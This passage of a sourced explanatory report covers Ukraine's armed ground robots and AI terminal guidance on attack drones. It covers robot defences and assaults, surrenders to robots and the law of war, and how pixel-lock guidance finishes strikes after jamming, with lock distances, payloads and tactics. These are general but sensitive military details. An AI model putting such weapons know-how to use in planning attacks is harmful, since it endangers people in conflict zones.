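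The robot was most useful in fog, rain and snow, when Russian groups tried to slip through because drones couldn't spot them, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which summarises a Telegraph report. The operator must then have relied more on the robot's own cameras, though bad weather also shortens the range of thermal cameras.

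Every two days the robot drove back to a crew sheltering about 4 km from the front, who serviced the gun, reloaded it and recharged the batteries, Zinkevych told Business Insider. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money. At that rate the robot made about 22 trips in 45 days. Driving took at least another half hour each way, so at first the robot was away from its post for roughly a tenth of the time. Zinkevych doesn't explain what covered the position while it was gone.

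The accounts also disagree about some basic facts:

- **Time at the post:** Defence Leaders, which draws on an interview that DevDroid conducted with Zinkevych, reports that the robot moved forward each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening. Business Insider mentions only the service trips every two days.
- **Place:** Most accounts describe a single crossroads or position, but Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot served at several positions, as observers requested it.
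- **Date:** Washington Technology places the mission in the summer of 2025 and Business Insider in December. It can't have fitted into December, because the army's news outlet had already reported all 45 days in ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), published on the 24th. NC13 was only formed in September, so autumn is the likeliest date.

All these accounts come originally from the unit, its parent corps or the company that sells the robot. The corps released a video of the robot firing, but the target is out of frame. Zinkevych's side also says that the Russians never hit the robot and never realised they were fighting a machine. The second claim appears to rest on the Ukrainians not having intercepted any radio message about it, but they could simply have missed one. None of the accounts gives the number of Russian attacks or casualties.

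A robot plausibly did the work of a machine-gun post for about six weeks. Zinkevych says it replaced three to six soldiers. But it had drones overhead and a service crew behind it, and it could only stop people from crossing ground that its gun covered. Tollast says in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry.

Retellings have also exaggerated the AI's role. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces", but the corps says a person fired the gun.

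Other units report shorter fights. Ukrainian sources claim that a TW-7.62 shot down two Russian drones in early 2026, then killed one Russian soldier and wounded another, and stayed in action under artillery fire (Newdick, 2026, *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*). The 5th Assault Brigade says its crew spotted an armoured carrier full of troops on a thermal camera at night and stopped it with a Droid (razomua.media, *Droid Platform, Browning Machine Gun and Logistics NRK-Kamikaze*).

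### The attack near Dobropillya

In July 2026 the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published a video of two armed robots attacking two houses where five Russian soldiers were hiding. All five died and no Ukrainian infantry took part, according to the regiment's statement in Gwara Media (2026). Noone places the houses north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, and says three aerial drones also took part.

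The robots, both TW 12.7s, went first and opened fire on the Russians. A heavy bomber drone and an FPV drone then finished the attack, according to razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*. Quadcopters watched from above and helped direct the fire. Artem, who commands the regiment's drone battalion, says one Russian ran to a neighbouring building, where a heavy drone hit him, and that both robots came back undamaged. He also says the Russians reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising it came from robots, according to Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*.

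A gun on the ground complements drones because it can keep shooting at a window or doorway for minutes, whereas an FPV drone explodes once. In this attack, the drones could hit the buildings while the robots' fire kept the Russians inside.

The evidence is better than for the 45-day defence because the video shows the robots shooting at the houses. The death toll and the robots' safe return are still only the regiment's claims, and the regiment chose the footage. The target was also unusually favourable. Noone describes the Russians as a small infiltration squad behind Ukrainian lines who thought nobody had noticed them, so the robots probably didn't have to cross ground that Russian troops were defending.

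Other attacks have gone worse. On 11 July Russia's defence ministry said its drones had destroyed two Ukrainian robots armed with machine guns in the Zaporizhzhia region, Kramarenko reports. This too is one side's claim. In November Russian drones defeated the attack by 28 armed robots, Axe reports. As with rescues, units have little reason to publicise their failures, so nobody outside the army can work out how often such attacks succeed.

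### The landing on the Kinburn Spit

On 13 July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced that it had landed an armed robot from an uncrewed boat on the Kinburn Spit, a narrow strip of Black Sea coast that Russia occupied in 2022. Newdick writes that the brigade's video shows the boat running onto the beach and lowering a ramp. A wheeled robot drives off and fires its machine gun at something beyond the beach, and the boat leaves.

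Bidochko compares the 2026 mission with an August 2024 raid on the same spit, in which Ukrainian special forces crossed the water, fought and withdrew. In 2026 no soldier had to cross. The brigade calls the mission the first of its kind in the world.

What the robot achieved is much less clear. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026) describes the shore as Russian-held but adds that neither side fully controls the spit. In June the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had reported that Russian troops had withdrawn under Ukrainian pressure, and Newdick couldn't establish whether any had returned. He suggests that the landing may have been reconnaissance, a demonstration of the technology, or both. He also found no information on whether the brigade tried to recover the robot.

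Sources disagree even about the robot's model. Newdick thinks it belongs to Roboneers' Rys family, while Noone calls it an ARK-1. DevDroid says in dev.ua's *A naval drone and a pair of NRCs dealt with the enemy* that the gun turret was its own Wolly 7.62. These claims may be compatible, since one company's turret can sit on another's vehicle. The landing shows that a boat can put an armed robot ashore, but it provides little evidence of how a robot would do against troops defending a beach.

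### Explosive robots

Some robots carry a bomb instead of a gun. An operator drives one up to a dugout, a building or a group of soldiers and detonates the bomb, which also destroys the robot. NC13 uses four-wheeled robots called "Hyenas" this way, and a mechanic in the unit told Reuters they carry 20 kg of explosives. The BBC reports that these robots run on batteries and, unlike buzzing aerial drones, make no sound to warn people inside a shelter.

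K2, a Ukrainian drone unit, announced its first kill with a ground robot carrying explosives in November 2025. Its soldiers steered the robot unnoticed to three Russians and set off the charge, according to the unit's Facebook post, quoted in Charter 97's *Ground-based Kamikaze Robot Eliminated Russian Occupiers For The First Time* (2025). In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building, the Lowy Institute reports.

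Crews also use the method against structures. NC13's deputy commander described a robot that pulled a trailer with three bombs onto a bridge on a Russian supply route, where the bombs exploded. In November 2026 a battalion commander described an old armoured personnel carrier that Ukrainian troops had converted into a remote-controlled bomb and driven into Russian lines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb*). Russia has explosive robots too, including one called Lyagushka ("Frog").

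A robot carrying explosives can reach a shelter that a machine gun can't shoot into. But robots can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can, Reuters notes, so someone still has to check who is left inside after the explosion.

### The K2 battalion and robots without a link

K2 announced on 3 August 2025 that it was forming the world's first battalion of ground robots (Frolova, *Ukraine Forms World's First Battalion of Ground-Based Unmanned Systems*). K2 grew out of a mechanised infantry battalion, became a drone regiment in December 2024 (Militarnyi, *K-2 Regiment Announces Formation of Unmanned Ground Systems Battalion*), and is now a brigade. Its robots have evacuated wounded soldiers as well as fought.

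Major Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands K2's battalion, told the BBC that its robots carry Kalashnikov machine guns and open fire in places where an infantryman would be afraid to appear. K2 itself gave the battalion the "world's first" label, and NC13 claims to be the world's first *attack*-robot unit, TechRadar reports. Both claims could be true, because K2's battalion does several jobs and NC13 specialises in combat.

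Afanasiev also told the BBC that "robot wars are already happening". In the same report, Poritskyi said that armed Ukrainian and Russian robots would fight each other "sooner or later", which suggests he didn't know of such a fight yet.

There will probably be many more armed robots. Maksym Vasylchenko, director of the manufacturer Tencore, expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026 and thought at least 10 to 15% of them would be armed. That would be at least 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, although the forecast comes from a company that sells ground robots.

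DevDroid is working on two changes that would make its robots less dependent on the operator. The first would bring a robot back if it loses contact. This could save many machines, because a robot that stops in the open is an easy target. The return function wouldn't involve any decision to shoot.

The second goes much further. DevDroid eventually wants to program a robot to drive to a place, watch for advancing soldiers, engage them "if necessary" and return after a set time. The BBC report doesn't make clear whether an operator would still approve each shot. If so, the robot would need a working link when it detected someone, and jamming could stop it from firing. If it could fire without a link, it would be an autonomous weapon, choosing its own targets among the people who came within range.

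Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose giving robots that power because civilians, including children and elderly people, still live where the army fights.

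## Can robots take prisoners and capture ground?

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots, and robots have cleared positions that Ukrainian infantry had failed to take. But in the best-documented cases, operators steered the robots remotely, and soldiers waited nearby to collect the prisoners or occupy the ground.

### The surrender near Lyman

On 27 January 2026 the manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to a Droid TW-7.62, the version of its robot with the smaller machine gun. In *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, Litnarovych cites unnamed sources who say that the 3rd Assault Brigade captured them in the Lyman sector, in the Donetsk region.

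The Russian soldiers come out of a building with their arms raised, one of them apparently covered in blood. A separate drone seems to be watching them, according to Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* reports that the soldiers walk up to the robot one at a time, take off their gear and lie down beside it.

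None of these accounts describes what happened before the men came out, including whether the robot had fired at them or how they knew what to do. They also leave out what happened next. A Droid can't search or restrain anyone, so soldiers must have taken over at some point. DevDroid said the "exchange fund", the pool of prisoners Ukraine can trade for its own captured soldiers, had grown, which implies that the men reached Ukrainian custody.

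The evidence suggests that the Droid was operated remotely. DevDroid said that "the mission was completed remotely", Litnarovych describes the robot as remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute describes it as remotely piloted. Euromaidan Press calls it an "autonomous combat machine", but the same article says that it works under remote supervision. The AI features DevDroid lists are for detecting, locking onto and tracking targets, and none of them would let a robot recognise a surrender and hold its fire. DevDroid would also have had a commercial reason to advertise an autonomous capture, but it didn't claim one.

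### What was new about it

The Lowy Institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. Hambling (2026), in *THE ADVANCE OF ROBOTS ON THE UKRAINIAN FRONT*, says more cautiously that such surrenders had happened before but apparently never on video. Even the claim about video is doubtful, because the 3rd Assault Brigade had published footage of an earlier surrender on 9 July 2025.

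O'Grady and Korolchuk (2025), in *Ukraine's Land Drone Use Doubles As Russian Troops Fear Of Them Grows*, reconstructed that earlier operation from the brigade's footage and interviews with its commanders. Russian troops had held two fortified positions in the Kharkiv region for two weeks despite repeated Ukrainian assaults. One morning in early June, an aerial drone blew up at the entrance to the Russian dugout. A ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines then toppled into the dugout and exploded. The operators waited and saw no movement, so they sent another drone and robot.

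The second robot stopped a few feet from the entrance. Before the operators detonated it, a Russian soldier put his head out and held up a piece of cardboard that read "We want to surrender". The pilot of a reconnaissance drone lowered it towards him to acknowledge the message, then tilted it to show him which way to go. Two unarmed Russians followed the drone down a lane to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. The operators later drove the robot into an empty field and blew it up, because Russian drones could have hit it on the way back.

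Reports from October 2025 describe the same case, though they can look like a separate one. O'Grady and Korolchuk's account appeared that month, and Charter 97's *For The First Time In The History Of Wars, The AFU Robots* (2025) retold it with some errors, describing the two prisoners as armed and crediting "artificial intelligence" with forcing them to surrender. People controlled both the robot and the drone.

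In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a robot fired a rocket into a trench and broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and that 17 Russians came out. This is probably a garbled account of the same operation, because the brigade, the region and the claim to be the first such capture all match. The brigade's own video and later interviews mention only two prisoners.

Robots had already helped to take prisoners before January 2026, but the robot used that month was more directly involved. In 2025 the Russians faced a bomb on wheels. O'Grady and Korolchuk say it had no camera, so the Russians could signal only to the drone above it, but dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault* says they also showed their sign to the robot's camera. In January the men surrendered to the robot itself, which had a gun and cameras and could be used again.

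In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, a Ukrainian reconnaissance officer who goes by Mengel describes another case, near Huliaipole in the south-east. He says the Russians heard a machine gun close by and gave up, not knowing that they were facing a robot. Ukrainian soldiers right behind it took them prisoner. Mengel's account is the only evidence, and he doesn't explain how he knows what the Russians believed.

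| Surrender | Robot | What the Russians did | Who took custody | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Kharkiv region | Carried explosives | Two men held up a sign and followed a drone | Waiting soldiers | O'Grady and Korolchuk |
| Video released January 2026, near Lyman | Machine gun | Three men lay down beside the robot | Not reported | Litnarovych, Euromaidan Press |
| Undated, near Huliaipole | Machine gun | Gave up to a gunner they thought was human | Soldiers behind the robot | Euromaidan Press |

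Robots also transport prisoners whom soldiers have already captured. In early January 2026, the security service's Alpha unit used a Droid to bring a prisoner back from the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026).

Surrenders to ground robots are probably still rare. According to the Lowy Institute, Mykhailo Fedorov said that more than 100 Russians surrendered "thanks to" unmanned systems during the winter. That number includes surrenders to aerial drones, which have been guiding prisoners since 2022.

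### Surrendering to a machine under the law of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. It covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering. A sign held up to a camera can count, because the treaty doesn't require the person to surrender to a human face to face. Whether the Russians near Huliaipole knew what was shooting at them doesn't affect whether they were protected.

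Someone has to see a surrender signal and respond to it. Ukraine already has experience of this with aerial drones. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, a Russian soldier can text ahead, arrange a time and follow a drone across the front with his hands up, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. In the June 2025 case, nobody had arranged a surrender, so the operators had to work out from video what the men in the dugout wanted. The operators' company commander, Mykola, feared a trap.

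Faking a surrender in order to kill is a war crime, but it happens, and infantry may have only a second to judge whether a surrender is real. Hambling argues that remote capture removes this pressure. If the surrender is a trick, the operator loses only a machine. An operator who is in no danger can usually wait, which also weakens the excuse for shooting too early.

Accepting a surrender is harder than recognising one. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, a surrender counts only where the other side can feasibly accept it. In 2025 soldiers were waiting at the end of the lane, but a robot alone several kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian soldier can't search prisoners, treat their wounds or protect them from Russian drones on the walk back. If unusual combat conditions make evacuation impossible, the Protocol requires captors to release their prisoners and take feasible precautions for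 their safety.

If nobody had been watching in June 2025, the second robot would presumably have exploded as planned and killed two men who were trying to surrender. A gun turret that fired at whatever its software labelled as a person would have the same problem, because the software would also label a man with his hands up as a person. Software could perhaps learn to recognise raised arms or a white flag. It would be much harder for it to interpret handwriting on cardboard, or to identify a man too badly wounded to make any sign, whom the law also protects.

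An operator can miss a surrender too, if jamming cuts the video or the picture is poor, and having a person at the screen doesn't guarantee a lawful decision. In February 2026, Ukrainian robots blew up a school in Kupiansk that Russian troops were using as a base. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, says in Deccan Herald that one Russian crawled out of the collapsed building and that an aerial drone killed him. The man was a lawful target if he could still fight and wasn't surrendering, but not if his wounds had incapacitated him, and it's unclear from Kopach's account which was the case.

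The Third Geneva Convention also requires captors to protect prisoners from "public curiosity", which the Red Cross takes to cover publishing images that identify them. A company that advertises a robot with a video of real prisoners needs to at least hide their faces.

### Zelensky's claim of April 2026

On 13 April 2026 President Zelensky said that "an enemy position was taken exclusively by unmanned platforms" for the first time in the war. He said that the Russians there had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. He didn't say where or when this had happened, but many outlets reported it as news. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* listed seven robot models as participants.

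The president was referring to the operation of June 2025. According to dev.ua, the Third Army Corps confirmed this and said that its NC13 unit had used four Targan robots, a model that isn't among the seven The Decoder lists. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) also traces the president's statement to the brigade's announcement the previous summer. 404 Media suggested that he meant a different attack, by the Khartiia Brigade, but acknowledged that nobody had reported any Russians surrendering there.

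The wording also came from the brigade, which in July 2025 announced an attack "without infantry and without casualties", according to Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*. But O'Grady and Korolchuk report that the plan included infantry, who were to advance several hundred yards after the explosions and finish the fight. After the surrender, infantry took over the whole treeline in about 15 minutes without firing a shot, a drone operator says in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. dev.ua reports 15 to 20 minutes.

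Phil, a junior sergeant who had been preparing to attack, told O'Grady and Korolchuk that his group never had to go forward. Other soldiers may have occupied the position instead. Either way, Zelensky's statement is fair if "taken" means that robots and drones did all the fighting, but misleading if it means that Ukraine gained the ground without sending anyone there.

Experts told The Moscow Times (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026) that Zelensky's statement was mainly a PR move, but also a sign of how important unmanned systems had become. Zelensky was about to meet European leaders and wanted to sell Ukrainian weapons abroad or trade them for others, according to the Deccan Herald article. Five months later, Fedorov launched his "Army of Robots", aiming to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. That is an odd goal if Ukraine had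 already reached it, though he may have meant something more ambitious than taking a single dugout.

### The earlier attack near Lyptsi

The June 2025 operation followed an earlier assault with only machines at the front, which Khartiia carried out in December 2024 near Lyptsi and the neighbouring village of Hlyboke, north of Kharkiv. Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) dates it to the early hours of 20 December.

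The brigade had about 2,000 soldiers holding five miles of front against about 6,000 Russians, according to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*. It sent dozens of machines: surveillance drones, mine-laying drones, robots carrying explosives and robots with machine guns. Boyer (2025) writes in *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, an analysis for the US Army, that they targeted positions Russian assault groups used as bases for attacks. CSIS found that operators controlled the ground robots by hand throughout.

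404 Media summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a Khartiia attack north of Kharkiv, based on footage that Ukraine provided. Russian FPV drones dived at the ground robots, and one robot that narrowly escaped fired its machine gun at the Russian line. Soldiers later entered the position to secure it and found Russian corpses. 404 Media dates the attack to December 2025, but it may have the year wrong, because the brigade, place and month match the attack at Lyptsi.

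A Khartiia officer told UNITED24 Media that intercepted messages showed the Russians near Lyptsi were "in a panic". The June 2025 attack was much smaller than this one, involving a handful of machines and one dugout. It was new mainly because the defenders came out alive.

Attacks since then have become more elaborate. At the school in Kupiansk, nets over the windows kept out aerial drones, so Kopach sent robots at night in a snowstorm that grounded Russian drones. One fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows, and two others carried bombs to the building. Kopach says at least nine died, counting the man who crawled out. In May the 100th Mechanised Brigade used one robot as a distraction while another brought 300 kg of explosives to a Russian shelter, according to 24 Kanal's *The first assault in history using only robots* (2026). Zinkevych, who commands NC13, says in dev.ua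 that by April 2026 his unit had carried out more than 50 operations like the one in June 2025.

The Deccan Herald article makes such attacks sound far more common by saying that Ukraine carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 with robots carrying explosives, guns or other weapons. That figure is the Ministry of Defence's total for the month, and the ministry describes the missions as logistics and evacuation.

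### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported the largest robot attack so far, in which the Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots and no infantry against Russian positions near Lyman. 24 Kanal identifies the defenders as part of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division, near the Chornyi Zherebets river.

Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* gives the Russian breakdown of the force:

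- 18 robots with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each
- 2 robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers
- 8 robots carrying explosives

The plan has to be inferred from the weapons. The Mk 19s, which can reach about 2 km, would suppress the defenders while the AT4 robots got close enough to hit bunkers and vehicles. The exploding robots would then drive into the trenches. Each AT4 fires only once, so the 18 AT4 robots had 36 shots between them. The eight exploding robots, out of 28 in total, would have been destroyed even if everything had gone well.

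The Russians say they stopped the attack with large numbers of FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air. Ground robots are slow and hard to hide from above, and Hambling writes that FPV drones seem to destroy most of the ones Ukraine loses. This force may have been especially exposed because none of the 28 robots on the Russian list had a machine gun, the weapon another Ukrainian robot reportedly used to shoot down two drones earlier in the year. Russian jamming may also have played a part. 24 Kanal calls it the main obstacle to larger attacks of this kind, because hills and vegetation already weaken the signal to a robot on the ground.

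Neither side's losses are public, so "repelled" could mean that the Russians destroyed every robot or that a few got through and achieved nothing. 24 Kanal states the numbers as fact, but its account traces back through a Telegram channel and an Israeli commentator, Igal Levin, to the same Russian posts, so it doesn't independently confirm them. There is some video of the battle, and the Russian channels called the attack worrying even as they claimed to have repelled it. Both make it less likely that the attack was invented.

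Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, since Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and "the next 28 might get through". That may be too optimistic, because Russia can replace its drones too, and a bigger group of robots is easier to spot. The successes at the dugout and the school involved a few robots against a small, isolated group of Russians, and at the school the weather kept Russian drones away.

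Ukraine is also trying to avoid driving robots through the kill zone. In September it used heavy drones to carry attack robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. 24 Kanal says the robots then travel "autonomously" to preset targets. If so, people still choose the targets, so the robots are semi-autonomous at most.

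### Russia's ground robots

Russia has armed ground robots too but has done less with them. In autumn 2025 its troops drove a Kurier robot with an automatic grenade launcher towards Ukrainian positions near Pokrovsk. A Ukrainian drone crew spotted and destroyed it, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). The Lowy Institute reports that Russia sharply increased its use of ground robots that winter and is working on models that carry and launch FPV drones. Defense One wrote in April 2026 that Russian robots occasionally evacuated the wounded but didn't take positions.

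When people talk about robots fighting robots, they mostly mean aerial drones attacking ground robots, which sometimes shoot back. The Khartiia attack north of Kharkiv and the November assault near Lyman were both fights of this kind. A fight between Ukrainian and Russian ground robots would be new.

### Can robots replace infantry?

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has argued that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. He argued that the reduction could eventually reach 80 percent.

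Biletskyi's corps has the most experience with ground robots, so his view deserves attention, but the corps also has an interest in promoting them. The words "up to" make the forecast hard to prove wrong, and Ukraine keeps its troop numbers secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether any unit now manages with fewer infantry. Even if a brigade were known to have 30 percent fewer infantry, the reason might be Ukraine's shortage of soldiers rather than a reduced need for them.

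The strongest evidence in Biletskyi's favour comes from his own corps. Zinkevych says in 24 Kanal that it retook more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman in September and October 2026, and that robots did up to 80 percent of the supply work and 90 percent of the evacuations. The outlet adds, without explaining the number, that robots in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry. The number may come from converting cargo into soldiers' loads, much as the Lowy Institute equates 200 tonnes of cargo with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kg each. But one soldier can make many trips in a month, so moving 10,000 loads doesn't take 10,000 soldiers.

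These figures mostly concern transport. If infantry spend much of their time carrying supplies and stretchers, robots could plausibly reduce the number of infantry a unit needs by 30 percent. An 80 percent reduction would require robots to take over much of the fighting and holding of ground as well.

RAND expects robots to support infantry rather than replace them for the foreseeable future, because they struggle with rough ground, control links and self-driving. Robert Tollast of RUSI doubts that they can hold territory. Better radios or software wouldn't fully solve that problem, because people would still have to search cellars, guard prisoners and spot Russian soldiers who crawl in behind the robots.

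The 45-day defence by a Droid is the best counterexample to Tollast's argument, though that robot relied on drones and a service crew. An attack can require an even larger crew. Khartiia said that dozens of planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists supported another robot-only attack near Kupiansk, UNITED24 Media reports. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told Trench Art that it "takes a lot of human operators behind the scenes", and that somebody has to deal with a robot that gets stuck in a field.

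Ground robots are also harder to operate than aerial drones. According to Defense One, an FPV drone can fly itself to a waypoint, wait there and reconnect after a brief signal loss, but a ground robot needs constant attention. Until ground robots can drive themselves, using them will mostly move soldiers from trenches to control rooms. That may let the army use people who couldn't serve as infantry, but it doesn't cut the number of soldiers needed by anything like 80 percent.

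Some soldiers will still have to go forward. Most ground robots last about 24 hours at the front before Russian troops destroy them or their batteries run out, according to the Deccan Herald article. After robots clear a trench, soldiers have to move in to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

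## How does a drone finish an attack after jamming cuts off its pilot?

An FPV drone with terminal guidance can finish its attack without a pilot because an onboard computer steers it for the last stretch. Jamming is usually strongest near the target, where a drone without this guidance most needs its pilot. The New York Times reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces put jammers around bunkers and artillery and on tanks and air-defence vehicles, so interference increases as the drone approaches. The drone may also lose its signal behind a hill as it descends.

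### Handing over the controls

NORDA Dynamics sells a small module called Underdog that attaches to other companies' drones. An attack with it goes like this, according to The New York Times:

1. The pilot, wearing video goggles, takes off and flies the drone by hand almost all the way to the target.
2. The pilot puts a square cursor over an object on the screen, and a small window shows it in close-up.
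3. The pilot selects "pixel lock", and the software takes over the controls.
4. The software keeps finding the object in the camera picture and steers towards it until impact.

The camera and computer are on the drone, so it can finish the attack without a radio link. If the link survives, the pilot can keep watching and take back control.

Following a marked target is much simpler than recognising one. The software only has to find the same patch of the picture again a moment later, without identifying it as a tank, a bus or a barn. During one Underdog test, the pilot turned the drone until the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and for a moment he could have locked onto it.

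Target recognition software attaches labels, and some drones have both kinds of software. Pilots told The New York Times that the Bumblebee draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before the pilot has noticed them. A person still has to pick the target. LB.ua, summarizing what Khartiia soldiers said in March 2026, reports that the Bumblebee can work "with a pilot and without", but this may only mean that it can finish an attack alone.

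In the strike on the warehouse at Borysivka, the Khartiia pilot Lipa chose the target, and the Bumblebee only had to follow it. He controlled the drone over the internet and pointed one of its two cameras at the eastern side of the building before handing over control. The drone hit the wall after losing its signal, so the guidance does work without a link, at least against a large, stationary target.

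A moving target is harder to hit than a stationary one. In the summer of 2025 NORDA sent an SUV along fields in western Ukraine while a New York Times reporter watched. The test pilot, Janusz, launched an unarmed drone, put the cursor on the car from less than a mile (1.6 km) away, selected pixel lock and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from about 65 metres up almost to the windscreen before Janusz took over again and pulled it away. He repeated the attack from more than 150 metres up. The driver manoeuvred for the next half-hour, but the drone closed in whenever it had a lock.

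An outside witness makes this better evidence than a company video, but the test was easy. The car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. The radio link also worked throughout, since Janusz needed it to pull the drone away. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched a similar test near Kyiv by another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, with an old Lada covered in protective nets as the target. The operator there also aborted the attack just before impact.

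### How long is the drone on its own?

Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres. By summer 2025, the fifth version of the software could do it from 2,000 metres. The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Litnarovych, in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. The New York Times puts the top speed of small attack drones at 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. At that speed, the time from lock to impact is:

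| Lock distance | Time to impact | Distance a truck covers at 40 km/h | Distance a person walks at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m (early Underdog) | 13 seconds | 140 m | 18 m |
| 500 m (TFL-1) | 16 seconds | 180 m | 22 m |
| 2,000 m (Underdog, summer 2025) | 64 seconds | 710 m | 90 m |

A slower drone takes longer to reach its target. In 13 seconds a driver may turn or brake, or someone may step out of a doorway. In 64 seconds a truck can drive into a village, a civilian car can pull up next to it, or the soldiers in a building can leave. A wounded man can crawl outside and raise his hands. Software that only follows an image will continue the attack in all of these cases.

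A pilot can abort for as long as the link lasts, as in both tests. The drone is on its own only once the link breaks, which may be well after the lock. Lipa may therefore have had a few seconds to call the Bumblebee back. But a pilot who locks on from 2,000 metres because he expects jamming should also expect to lose the chance to abort. If he waits until the drone is 400 metres from the target, he can watch the target for longer, but the jammer may bring the drone down first. The longer range makes the weapon more useful, but the pilot may have last seen the target a minute before the drone hits.

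### How many drones have it?

NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of 2025. X-Drone, whose software can look for a type of target such as an oil tank, had provided more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by then, according to its founder. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year. If "millions" means at least two million, the two companies together equipped no more than about 4 percent of a year's production. Other companies also sell terminal guidance, but The New York Times found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

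The Fourth Law says it can make hundreds of thousands of modules and drones a month, and that more than a dozen large drone manufacturers are adding its technology to their products. The capacity figure doesn't show how many modules are at the front. At least one brigade, the 58th, has flown drones with the company's TFL-1 module since March 2025. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot in the brigade who goes by Mex described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

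In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 different products with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian forces use to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. These products don't all do the same job. For example, the 46 AI products on the state's online weapons market include target recognition, image stabilisation and terminal guidance. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI.

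Axe dates the technology's large-scale use in FPV drones to 2025 and in larger, fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to 2026. The larger drones have a range of 30 to 200 km, cost thousands of dollars each and home in on their targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The best known is the Hornet, made by the same company as the Bumblebee. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) identifies the company as Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat. Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian corps launches so many Hornets against supply trucks, up to 100 miles (160 km) behind the front, that the drones sometimes cross paths in the air.

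### How often do they hit?

A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance", The New York Times reports. A direct hit doesn't necessarily destroy anything, as the wall at Borysivka shows. It's also unclear from the phrase whether the manufacturer counted every drone that took off or only those that got close enough to lock on. If it counted every drone, those that crashed on the way or never found a target would lower the rate.

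The estimate of 70 to 80 percent by CSIS is similar, but it rests partly on interviews with manufacturers, so it's weak confirmation.

Claims about how much the software improves hit rates depend heavily on the hit rate without it, and estimates of that rate also differ. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 percent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets, which is the low end of CSIS's range for hand-flown strikes. In 2024, GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, citing Reuters, reported a hit rate of 30 to 50 percent for piloted drones and a forecast of 80 percent with AI.

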